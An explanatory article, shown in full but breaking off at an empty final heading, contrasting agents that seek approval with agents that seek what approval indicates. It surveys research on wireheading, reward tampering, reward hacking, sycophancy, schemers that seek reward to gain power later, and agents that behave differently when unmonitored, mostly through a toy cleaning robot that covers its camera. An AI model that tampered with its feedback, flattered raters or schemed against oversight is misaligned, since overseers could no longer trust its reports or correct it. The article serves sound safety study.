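# Agents that seek approval and agents that seek what approval indicates

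## What is the difference between seeking approval and seeking what approval indicates?

Many artificial agents learn from feedback. A person or a program scores what the agent does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The people who arrange the scoring usually care less about the score itself than about something they expect it to track, such as a clean floor or an honest answer. An agent trained this way may end up aiming at either one. The two aims lead to the same behaviour while the scoring is accurate, but to different behaviour when the scoring is wrong, absent or open to interference.

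The usual setting is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a language model. At any moment the world is in some state. The agent takes an action, which changes the state, and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Afterwards, developers typically stop adjusting the policy and put the agent to use, and there may no longer be any reward.

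The signal is the feedback an agent receives, such as a reward number, a rating or the verdict of a grader (the person, program or model that scores the agent's output). The target is what the people giving the feedback want, and what they mean the signal to indicate. Carlsmith (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether trained models might fake good behaviour. When humans train a model by approving of its answers, Carlsmith is inclined to say that the goal of the training is the helpfulness or honesty they approve of, not the approval itself. It is not always obvious, though, where the thing measured ends and the measuring begins.

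An approval-seeking agent chooses actions to gain approval. A target-seeking agent chooses actions to achieve what approval indicates, which is its target, and uses approval as evidence about that target. Approval can help the agent judge whether it has reached the target and, if nobody has told it exactly what they want, work out what the target is.

### The cleaning robot

Suppose a robot's job is to clean a room monitored by a camera. The robot gets a reward of 1 when the camera reports a clean room and 0 when it reports a dirty one. The signal is the camera's report, and the target is a clean room. The room starts out dirty. The robot can clean it, which works 90% of the time, or hang a picture of a clean room in front of the lens, which always produces a report of "clean" but leaves the room dirty.

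Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give definitions that fit this case. One of their agents values an action $a$ by the reward it expects to observe, the other by how good it expects the resulting state to be:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

$B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The utility function $u$ assigns a number to each state of the world according to how good it is. If $u$ is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one, cleaning scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on both formulas, but the picture scores very differently on the two.

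| Action | Expected reading | Expected cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hang the picture | 1.0 | 0 |

The agent that maximises the reading hangs the picture, while the agent that maximises cleanliness cleans the room. Both assign the same probabilities and correctly predict that hanging the picture will leave the room dirty. They differ only in the last factor of the sum, which is $r$ for the first agent and $u(s)$ for the second. As Everitt and Hutter observe, the reward does not appear in the utility agent's formula, so that agent gains nothing by raising it.

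The robot that values cleanliness still has a use for the camera, because the cleaning fails one time in ten and the camera's report is how the robot finds out. It therefore has a reason to keep the report accurate, while the approval-seeking robot has a reason to keep it favorable.

The example is simpler than most real cases because someone has written down the robot's utility function $u$. This is hard to do when the goal is something vague, like making humans happy, so much of the interest is in agents that must work out $u$ from the rewards they receive. It is harder than the table suggests to determine whether such an agent would also leave the camera alone.

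### Habits without a goal

Training can also produce a third kind of agent, which has neither aim. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a person who presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing trash and cans, not buttons, so the training update strengthens routines such as "if something that looks like trash is in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Reward can therefore shape the robot without any part of the robot representing reward. Whether training usually works out this way is disputed.

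In the room with the camera, a robot of this kind might have a routine that starts the vacuum whenever it sees dust. On an ordinary day it does as well as the other two. It doesn't hang the picture because none of its routines makes it do so, not because it cares about the state of the room. If there is a tray of ornamental sand on the floor, it will vacuum up the sand, regardless of what the owners want or what the camera shows.

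Such a robot could also end up covering the lens. Suppose that early in training it knocked a picture off a shelf, the picture came to rest against the camera, and the robot received a reward. Training would strengthen whatever routine came before the reward, and after a few repetitions the robot would block lenses regularly without any notion of why this led to reward. Something similar happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to circle endlessly, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, does not count the boat as reward-seeking because the agent had no awareness of its situation. A blocked lens is therefore weak evidence that a robot seeks approval unless one also knows how the robot came to block it.

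Carlsmith adds a related case, an agent that does have a goal, but the wrong one. An agent rewarded for collecting gold coins, in a world where coins are the only gold objects, may learn to pursue gold things in general. In a world full of gold cupcakes, it goes for the cupcakes and its reward falls. This agent is seeking neither the intended target nor the reward signal.

There is no sharp line between habits and goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats both as "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence what it does. An "X-seeker" is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to X, where X can be anything from long-run power to a closing bracket after an opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris are explicit that this is a way of predicting a model's outputs from its inputs, not a claim that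 the network contains anything like a desire. The same applies to words like "want" and "seek" whenever they are used about machines.

### Praise, praiseworthiness and the experience machine

In a chapter of his eighteenth-century treatise *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith distinguishes people's love of praise, which is the desire for others' good opinion, from their love of praiseworthiness, which is the desire to deserve that opinion even if nobody ever voices it. Smith did not think that people acquire the second desire merely by generalising from the first. If anything, he thought, much of the pleasure of being praised depends on already wanting to deserve it, and praise pleases a sensible person because it is "some sort of proof of praise-worthiness".

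Smith's best example is a man who bribes all the judges in his own lawsuit. Their unanimous verdict wins him the case, but it cannot assure him that he was in the right. If he had gone to court only to learn whether he was in the right, he would never have bribed them. Smith generalises that if we valued praise only as proof that we deserved it, we would never try to get it by unfair means. But he thinks people also value praise for its own sake, which is why even people well above the ordinary have sometimes cheated for it.

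Smith also noticed that people care more about others' judgement when they are less sure of their own. Young poets cannot tell whether their verses are good, so reviews delight or crush them. Mathematicians can check their own proofs, and Smith reports that the two greatest he had known, Robert Simpson and Matthew Stewart, seemed untroubled when the public ignored their work. We would expect this pattern if people value praise as evidence, since evidence is most useful to someone who does not already know the answer. Someone who wanted only praise would have no reason to care less about it after checking a proof.

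Two centuries later the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked whether you would plug into a device that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. He thought most people would decline, because they care about really writing the novel, not only about how writing it would feel. In a 1989 version he described an artist whose critics and friends pretend to admire his work but snicker behind his back. The artist enjoys the admiration because he believes it is real, and he wants it to be real. According to Everitt and Hutter, their agent that maximises reward would enter the machine, and their agent that maximises utility would not.

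Nozick's experience machine has lost some of its force as an argument against the theory that only experiences make a life go well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports two studies in which 84% and 71% of respondents preferred not to plug in, but about a third of those who refused in the first study had rejected the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. The distinction between the two kinds of agent rests on a much weaker claim than Nozick's argument does, namely that an agent can rank a state of the world above the experience of that state. The robot that cleans does this with only a different term in a sum.

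### Neighbouring terms

Writers on this subject use several overlapping terms. An agent wireheads when it takes control of its own reward signal so that the signal no longer depends on the target. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and discovers that it can make its sensors report 1 regardless of the board. Putting a picture over the lens is a simple version of this. Reward tampering is broader and covers any interference with the process that produces the signal. A robot that turned the camera away from the worst corner would be tampering but not quite wireheading, because the report would still depend on the rest of the floor.

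Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the trainers did not intend, with or without tampering. Sweeping the dust under the rug is reward hacking even though it doesn't tamper with the camera. Sycophancy is telling people what they would like to hear at the expense of what is true or useful, which tends to earn good ratings from them. A model can be sycophantic without planning to please anyone. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists sycophantic remarks and hardcoded answers to software tests among the narrow tendencies that training may leave in a model because they happened to score well.

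Reward-seeking is a disposition, whereas wireheading, tampering, hacking and sycophancy are things an agent does. In experiments on language models, it is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues turn this definition into a measurement. They use the term more broadly than most earlier writers, to cover graders in tests and monitors in everyday use as well as the reward in training.

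### Approval as an end and as a means

An approval-seeking agent may want the signal for its own sake (terminally) or as a means to something else (instrumentally). Suppose a robot's real aim is to fill the cellar with batteries, and its owners scrap any robot whose readings are poor. The robot will keep its readings high, whether by mopping or by faking them with a picture, for as long as a low reading could get it scrapped. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it pursues high reward in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

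While the grader is watching and has some leverage, the terminal and the instrumental seeker both do whatever they believe scores well, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately does not separate them. They behave differently when a high score now would reduce their influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully tell a model that it has full control of its own training process inside an isolated container. A terminal seeker, which seeks reward on the current task for its own sake, should, in theory, set its reward to the maximum. An instrumental seeker, which seeks high scores only to stay in use, has a reason to hold back, because developers who see it maximize its reward may decide not to deploy it. The test works only if the model believes the developers, and Redwood Research thinks it quite likely would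 not.

Even terminal approval-seeking is a family of motives. An agent might want the reward for a whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, or it might want only the return on its current action. The return is the sum of the rewards from that moment on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

When a single reward arrives at the end of the episode and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), every action has the same return, so the two motives produce the same behaviour. Other agents might want to be the version that developers keep and deploy, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood Research groups all of these as "fitness-seekers" and, in a later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, judges them in many ways safer than schemers.

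An agent can seek approval instrumentally without having a bad aim. A robot that cares only about clean rooms has a reason to keep its owners satisfied, since it can't clean if they scrap it. If it had failed to clean and one more poor reading would get it scrapped, it might hang the picture so that it could keep cleaning rooms in the future.

### What controls the choice

We therefore can't tell these kinds of agent apart by how well they behave. Carlsmith compares two engineers at a company that makes widgets. One tries to build the widget the company wants, and the other tries to get a good performance review. If the reviews are accurate, both hand in the same widget. They differ in what they would do if the reviews began to reward something else. Similarly, an approval-seeking robot watched by an excellent camera may keep a room spotless for years, while a target-seeking robot that misunderstands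 what its owners count as clean may throw out the papers on the desk.

Real agents may well have both motives, as Carlsmith expects of trained models and Smith found in people. Suppose the robot gives weight $w$ to the reading and $1-w$ to actual cleanliness. Cleaning is worth $0.9w + 0.9(1-w) = 0.9$ and the picture is worth $w$, so the robot hangs the picture only if $w$ is above 0.9. A robot that puts 80% of its weight on the reading will choose to clean every time, and its owners will see nothing wrong. But if a harder stain lowers the chance of success to 70%, the same robot, with the same motives, will hang the picture. Smith thought that people often don't know how far they act from love of praise and how far from love of praiseworthiness, and that others almost never know. He wrote that onlookers decide according to their habits of thinking and how much they like the person.

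## When would the two kinds of agent act differently?

An approval-seeking agent and a target-seeking agent with the same beliefs act differently only when they rank the available actions differently. In Everitt and Hutter's two formulas, their rankings can differ only if, in some state, the average reward the agent expects to observe, $\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,r$, differs from the state's utility $u(s)$. Otherwise, $V_{\text{reward}}(a) = V_{\text{utility}}(a)$ for every action.

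The two agents can act the same even when the reward is imperfect. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera misreads the room one time in ten, whether the room is clean or dirty. A clean room then earns 0.9 on average and a dirty one 0.1, so $V_{\text{reward}} = 0.1 + 0.8\,V_{\text{utility}}$. Cleaning scores 0.82 and doing nothing scores 0.1, so both robots clean. The agents act differently only if the errors favour some outcomes over others by enough to change which action scores highest, as the picture in front of the lens does.

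Everitt and Hutter model such errors with a function $d_s$, which turns the reward the judge gives into the reward the agent sees. When the sensor works, $d_s$ changes nothing. In a small simulation, they gave an agent 20 states to choose from, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor (accurate, sign reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at the maximum of 3). The agent that maximised reward always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3.

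### The delusion box

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real agent's sensors are part of the world, and the agent may be able to change them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this possibility with a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent acts on the world and supplies a program. The box runs the program on whatever the environment sends and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves its input unchanged.

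Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look. All four are modelled on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and that no real computer could run.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be its probability that a delusion box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $P$. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it full reward. It will therefore use the box once

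$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that expects to average 0.5 by honest work needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. The better an agent expects to do by honest work, the more evidence it needs before it will abandon that work.

The goal-seeking agent has a goal instead of a reward, and the goal is a function of its observations. It gets 1 for achieving the goal, and less the longer it takes. A robot's goal might be to see a clean floor. The box can supply that sight directly, so the agent works out the shortest series of observations that would count as success and programs the box to produce it. If that takes three steps and cleaning the floor takes ten, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help here, because the agent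 also controls the observations that the goal depends on.

The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It also uses the box to replace a complicated world with a sequence it can predict. Like the goal-seeking agent, it blinds itself by doing so, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and still see everything else.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box. It would learn nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but it isn't target-seeking in the sense that matters to people who want a room cleaned, because it would study the floor but have no reason to clean it.

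An agent that has taken over its own reward may still be active in the world. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the only alternative program always gives itself a reward of 0, and the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact.

Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments rather than full proofs. The argument about reward is short and convincing given its assumptions, but it depends partly on the agent having explored enough to find the box and learn what it does. An agent that has never come across such an opportunity may not act on it, whatever it values.

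### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the trouble comes from defining utility over observations. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, and then computes utility from the state of the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history of actions and observations, $q$ is the model it has learned, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states. The agent averages the utilities of the possible hidden histories, weighting each by how likely it is given the agent's experience.

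In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess from the previous step matches the variable. It sees the variable through a sensor that it can override. While exploring, it notices that when it stops overriding the sensor, the sensor shows the earlier value again. Something other than the sensor must have been storing that value, so the agent's model represents the sensor and the variable separately, and the utility function is defined on the variable.

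With the sensor working, the agent can predict the variable on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overrides the sensor permanently, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. An agent that earned 1 for matching the sensor would override it every time and average 1.

Hibbard's agent avoids self-delusion because it needs accurate information to act well. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason no longer applies if the world is fully predictable, because an agent with a perfect model of the world doesn't need to observe it. Such an agent would neither gain nor lose anything by using the delusion box.

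The approach also requires the designer to describe the target before knowing what the agent's model will look like. A utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy works only if something in the learned model corresponds to John Smith and his health. The model must also be accurate. Hibbard (2013) responds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

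Everitt and Hutter raise a different problem. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a utility function over states can give its highest value to states in which the sensor is stuck at the maximum. An agent with such a function follows the formula for $V_{\text{utility}}$ exactly and still covers the lens. Their proof that a utility agent has no motive to delude itself requires the utility function to ignore the condition of the sensors. An agent is therefore target-seeking because of what its $u$ depends on, not simply because it has a utility function.

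### Judging the future by present standards

Suppose the designers have a program that correctly scores how good a state of the world is. They can connect it to an agent in two ways. They can put it in a module that issues rewards and have the agent predict and maximise the module's output. This agent will rewrite the module if it can, because it predicts that the rewritten module would give higher rewards. Or they can have the agent run the program on each future it imagines, including futures in which someone has rewritten the program. This agent scores those futures with the program as it is now, so a dirty floor scores no better in a future where the rewritten program would rate it highly.

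Hibbard gives a human example of this. Someone deciding whether to start using methamphetamine can foresee that, as an addict, they would no longer care about their health or family. They judge that future by what they care about now, so they refuse. Hibbard also proves that an agent that evaluates its options this way won't change its own utility function, as long as it makes only changes that are strict improvements and the environment can't read or alter its program.

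Stopping an agent from seizing a scoring program that its designers already have is sometimes called the easy problem of wireheading. Having the agent judge possible futures by the present program (current-reward-function optimisation) solves it. The hard problem arises when nobody can write the program because the standard exists only in people's judgement. An agent that aims to satisfy a person might manipulate that person into being easy to satisfy. Agents that must learn their utility function face this problem. An agent that has been given one can face it too, if the function is too complicated to compute and the agent has to guess the result.

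### Five situations that separate them

Tampering is the most studied case in which the two kinds of agent act differently. The table applies five other cases to the cleaning robot, assuming that the approval-seeking robot wants good readings for their own sake and that both robots know how the camera works.

| Situation | Approval-seeking robot | Target-seeking robot |
|---|---|---|
| It can tamper with the camera | Hangs the picture | Cleans |
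| The camera is off | Stops cleaning, or turns the camera on first | Cleans |
| The camera mistakes a good cleaning product for dirt | Avoids the product | Uses the product |
| It can check the floor, but the check can't affect the reading | Doesn't bother | Checks, and cleans again if necessary |
| It can repair a faulty camera | Repairs it if the fault lowers its readings | Repairs it if accurate readings would help keep rooms clean |

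### When the signal is off

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, provide a formal model of the camera that is off. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Parisi and colleagues add a second process, the monitor, which determines what the agent sees of its reward. The environment always produces a reward $r^{E}_t$, but the agent sees only $\hat r^{E}_t$, which may be blank (written $\bot$). Being monitored can also carry its own reward or cost, $r^{M}_t$. The agent's task is to maximise

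$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^{E}_t + r^{M}_t\right)$$

with $\gamma$ discounting later rewards as before, and with the true $r^{E}_t$ in the sum whether or not the agent sees it. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, and the water dries before the owner returns, the robot never gets any negative feedback. The spill counts against it all the same.

Parisi and colleagues tested several ways for a learning agent to handle steps where it doesn't see its reward. Their agents moved around a nine-cell grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −10 for stepping on certain cells. In one version, an agent could take a penalty of 0.2 at any step to see its reward.

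An agent that treated blanks as zeros learned to walk straight across the penalty cells unmonitored. It asked for monitoring, which lowered its total reward, only when it was about to collect a positive reward. An agent that learned nothing from steps with blanks ended up asking for monitoring at every step. A third agent used the rewards it had seen to model the reward for each action, and filled in the blanks from that model. It avoided the penalty cells and stopped asking for monitoring. It also found the best policy in a harder version, where it had to press a button in the grid to turn monitoring on or off. *Beyond Optimism*, a 2024 paper on exploration in such settings, uses a similar example, in which the best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with the monitor off and collect a reward that the agent never sees.

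The agent that treats blanks as zeros behaves much as we would expect an approval-seeker to, and the agent with the reward model behaves like a target-seeker. But the agent with the reward model pursues the score it would have received if watched, which matches the target only if that score is right. Parisi and colleagues' proof that the reward model leads to the best policy assumes a truthful monitor, meaning that any reward the agent sees is the true one. If the agent had once received a high reward for covering a lens, its model would predict high rewards for covering lenses, whether or not it was being watched.

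In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) applied the idea to a larger problem, using neural networks instead of tables. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room and loses points for overwatering. As in the small grid, the version that treated blanks as zeros kept asking for monitoring, while the version with a reward model soon stopped. They then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. The robot with the reward model watered plants about equally well in both halves, although it had never seen a reward in the right half.

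Next, they put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but it never saw the penalty. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. It worked just as hard when unobserved, but it was wrong about what its owners wanted and got no feedback to correct this. Someone who saw only the overwatered cacti might conclude that the robot behaves badly when nobody is scoring it.

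Caution can reduce this kind of mistake. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that scored well even under the most pessimistic of them. The ordinary robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. The cautious robot watered it about 80% less, and watered the familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, prove that their method finds a policy with the best possible worst case even when some rewards are never visible.

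Good behaviour with the signal off is also limited evidence that an agent seeks what approval indicates. An approval-seeking robot may keep cleaning if it suspects the camera is secretly on, or that someone will inspect the room later and score it.

### When the signal is wrong

A signal can be wrong without any tampering. Suppose a disinfectant gets the floor clean 95% of the time but leaves a film that the camera always reads as dirt, while plain water works 70% of the time and leaves no film. Disinfectant then has an expected reading of 0 and an expected cleanliness of 0.95, while both figures are 0.7 for water. The approval-seeking robot uses water, and the target-seeking robot uses disinfectant despite the zero reading. Choosing disinfectant is stronger evidence of target-seeking than refusing to tamper, because a robot might refuse out of habit or fear of being caught, but a robot that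 wants high readings has no obvious reason to accept a zero.

The robot has to know about the error, though. Parisi and colleagues describe a monitor that reports any reward below −1 as −1 and any reward above 1 as 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. A loop that brings −10 and then +2 therefore looks the same as one that brings −1 and then +1. An agent that assumes these readings are accurate will be indifferent between the two loops, even if it cares only about the true reward. If it knows about the limits, it can at least suspect that the true reward behind a −1 is lower.

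Now suppose the camera is stuck on "clean". The robot has cleaned the floor once, with a 90% chance of success. For a penalty of 0.02, it can check the floor with a hand-held sensor that isn't connected to the camera, and clean again if the floor is still dirty. This raises the chance of a clean floor from 0.9 to 0.99, so the target-seeking robot expects 0.97 after the penalty if it checks, and 0.9 if it doesn't. The approval-seeking robot gets a reading of 1 either way, so checking would only lose it 0.02. A knowledge-seeking robot might also check out of curiosity, so the test must include whether the robot cleans again after finding the floor dirty, which only the target-seeking robot would do.

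A chance to repair the camera best distinguishes the two robots when the fault favours the robot. Both robots may fix a camera that reads clean floors as dirty, but only the target-seeking robot has a reason to fix one that reads dirty floors as clean. Even then, the repair must bring some benefit, such as better information for the robot or for owners who decide when to send it out. If the robot will clean only once and nobody will use the reading, the camera's condition makes no difference to $V_{\text{utility}}$, so the robot may not repair it.

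A target-seeking robot may also be wrong about whether it or the camera is at fault. If it believes that papers on a desk are dirt, and the camera reads the papered desk as clean, the robot will think the camera is broken. It may then "repair" an accurate camera for the same reason it would repair a faulty one.

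## Does treating reward as evidence remove the motive to tamper with it?

The target-seeking robot in these examples already has a utility function. If its designers can't write one down, they might instead build an agent that is unsure what $u$ is and treats each reward as evidence about it. Whether this agent has a motive to fake its rewards depends on how it updates its beliefs. With the simplest update rule, it tampers exactly as a reward maximiser would, even though a faked reward is no evidence about $u$ and so seems to give it no reason to tamper.

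### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts with a pool of possible utility functions. It also has a rule that gives the probability of each function in the light of everything the agent has done and seen. It chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations that might follow from $a$. The agent scores each possible future by the utility functions it would consider likely by then, not by the ones it considers likely now.

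*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's design, shows why this matters with the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Suppose the drone thinks the two equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges the delivery by its present beliefs, either destination is worth 0.5 even after it finds out, so finding out only loses it 0.1. If it uses the beliefs it will have afterwards, finding out leads to a delivery worth 1, for a total of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The drone is therefore willing to learn only if it judges the future by its later beliefs.

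An agent with a known utility function avoids wireheading by judging every future by its present standard. A value learner can't do this without losing its reason to learn, so it may prefer futures in which it will have convenient beliefs.

*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that the inner sum, $\sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h)$, is a fixed function of the history. Dewey's agent therefore maximises a single unchanging utility function, and whether it tampers depends on what $P(u \mid h)$ is for histories that include tampering. In the essay's example, the agent has a button that rewrites people's brains. If people supply the evidence about $u$, and pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility, the design is unsafe.

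### Learning a utility function from rewards

Everitt and Hutter give a specific rule for $P(u \mid h)$ in a design they call value reinforcement learning. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, has a true utility function $u^*$ that the agent doesn't know. The agent's action leads to a state $s$, and the principal issues an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only $r = d_s(\check r)$, where the delusion function $d_s$ again represents the condition of the sensor.

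The agent has two sets of beliefs. As before, $B$ covers what will happen, including which reward the agent will observe. $C$ covers which utility function is the true one, and starts with a prior $C(u)$. A principal with utility function $u$ would issue the reward $u(s)$, so when the agent sees a reward $r$, it discards every function that gives $s$ a different value. Bayes' rule rescales the rest:

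$$C(u \mid s,r) = \dfrac{C(u)}{C(r \mid s)} \quad\text{if } u(s) = r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $C(r \mid s)$ is the total prior probability of the functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent then values an action by how good the resulting state will be according to the functions that remain:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r)$$

This agent ranks every action exactly as the reward maximiser does, even though it seems to use the reward only as evidence. Every utility function that remains after the update has $u(s) = r$, so the average of $u(s)$ over those functions is also $r$. Replacing that part of the sum with $r$ gives the formula for $V_{\text{reward}}$.

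Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that considers two utility functions. Losing is bad under $u_1$, the true one, and good under $u_2$.

| | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (prior 2/3) | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ (prior 1/3) | 0 | 1 |

The program can reach either position with certainty and can set its reward sensor however it likes. With a working sensor, the neutral position is worth 0. Now suppose it loses on purpose with the sensor stuck at 1. The true function would have given −1, so the program discards it:

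$$C(u_2 \mid \text{loss}, 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot 1}{\tfrac23 \cdot 0 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1} = 1$$

The program is now certain that losing is good, so it values the loss at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. It has to lose for this to work, because both functions give 0 in the neutral position and a reading of 1 there would fit neither.

The program makes this mistake because it treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward, even though it correctly predicts that the sensor will be stuck. A stuck sensor reads 1 whichever function is true, so an agent that took the sensor's condition into account would keep its beliefs at 2/3 and 1/3 and value the loss at −1/3. The negative result therefore applies to agents whose update rule ignores whether the sensor is stuck, not to every agent that treats reward as evidence.

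In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter say that an agent with a correct model of its sensor could maximise the expected inner reward directly, which would probably solve the problem. But they fear that designers could rarely specify such a model. If the agent represents the world in a neural network, someone would have to work out which of the network's internal states correspond to a broken sensor.

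### Conservation of expected evidence

Their own solution restricts which actions the agent may take. It builds on a basic fact about probability, which is that nobody can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of milk in the fridge will think it more likely after seeing milk and less likely after seeing none, but these changes must average out to zero. Deciding to look is not itself evidence about the milk. For a hypothesis $x$ and an observation that will turn out to be $o$ or not $o$,

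$$P(x \mid o)\,P(o) + P(x \mid \neg o)\,P(\neg o) = P(x)$$

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, asked for the same property in an agent's beliefs about values. In one example, "Cake or Death", an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers, whose answer will determine which it ought to do. If it thinks either answer equally likely, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$. Without asking, its best option is to cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5, so it asks.

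Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent would bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. If the question were about an ordinary fact, predicting the answer would already have changed the agent's mind. Here its values change only if it hears the answer, so it can keep its current values by not asking. The missing requirement, which Armstrong calls "conservation of expected ethics", is that whatever action the agent takes, the expected later probability that a utility function is correct must equal its present probability.

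Everitt and Hutter enforce a version of this by allowing only consistency-preserving actions. An action qualifies if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

The agent must give each reading the same probability that it gives to the true utility function assigning that value. Losing at chess with a working sensor meets this condition, because $B$ and $C$ both assign probability 2/3 to −1 and 1/3 to 1. Losing with the sensor stuck at 1 fails it, because $B(1 \mid s)$ is 1 and $C(1 \mid s)$ is only 1/3.

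It takes one line to prove that the agent can't expect an action of this kind to shift its beliefs. A function $u$ survives the update only if the reading is $r_u = u(s)$, which the agent expects with probability $B(r_u \mid s)$. The condition makes this equal to $C(r_u \mid s)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and the expected later probability of $u$ is its prior:

$$B(r_u \mid s) \times \dfrac{C(u)}{C(r_u \mid s)} = C(u)$$

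Substituting this into the value formula gives the no-wireheading theorem. For an agent restricted to consistency-preserving actions,

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer affects the value of a state, which the agent calculates from its prior over utility functions. In the chess example, the neutral position is still worth 0, but a loss is now worth $\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13$, so the program avoids losing. It can still learn, because if it lost with a working sensor, it would know for certain from the reading which utility function was true.

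The condition doesn't rule out all tampering. Everitt and Hutter say that a sensor stuck at 0 would also meet it in this example, as would one that swaps 1 and −1. By their definition, both sensors meet it only in the neutral position, where the reading would have been 0 anyway, and fail it after a loss.

They also tried the restriction in their 20-state simulation, where the reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only the states in which the sensor was accurate. This checks the algebra more than it tests the idea, because they built the agent's predictions $B$ from a prior over the same ten utility functions and a correct description of every sensor.

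### What the theorem takes for granted

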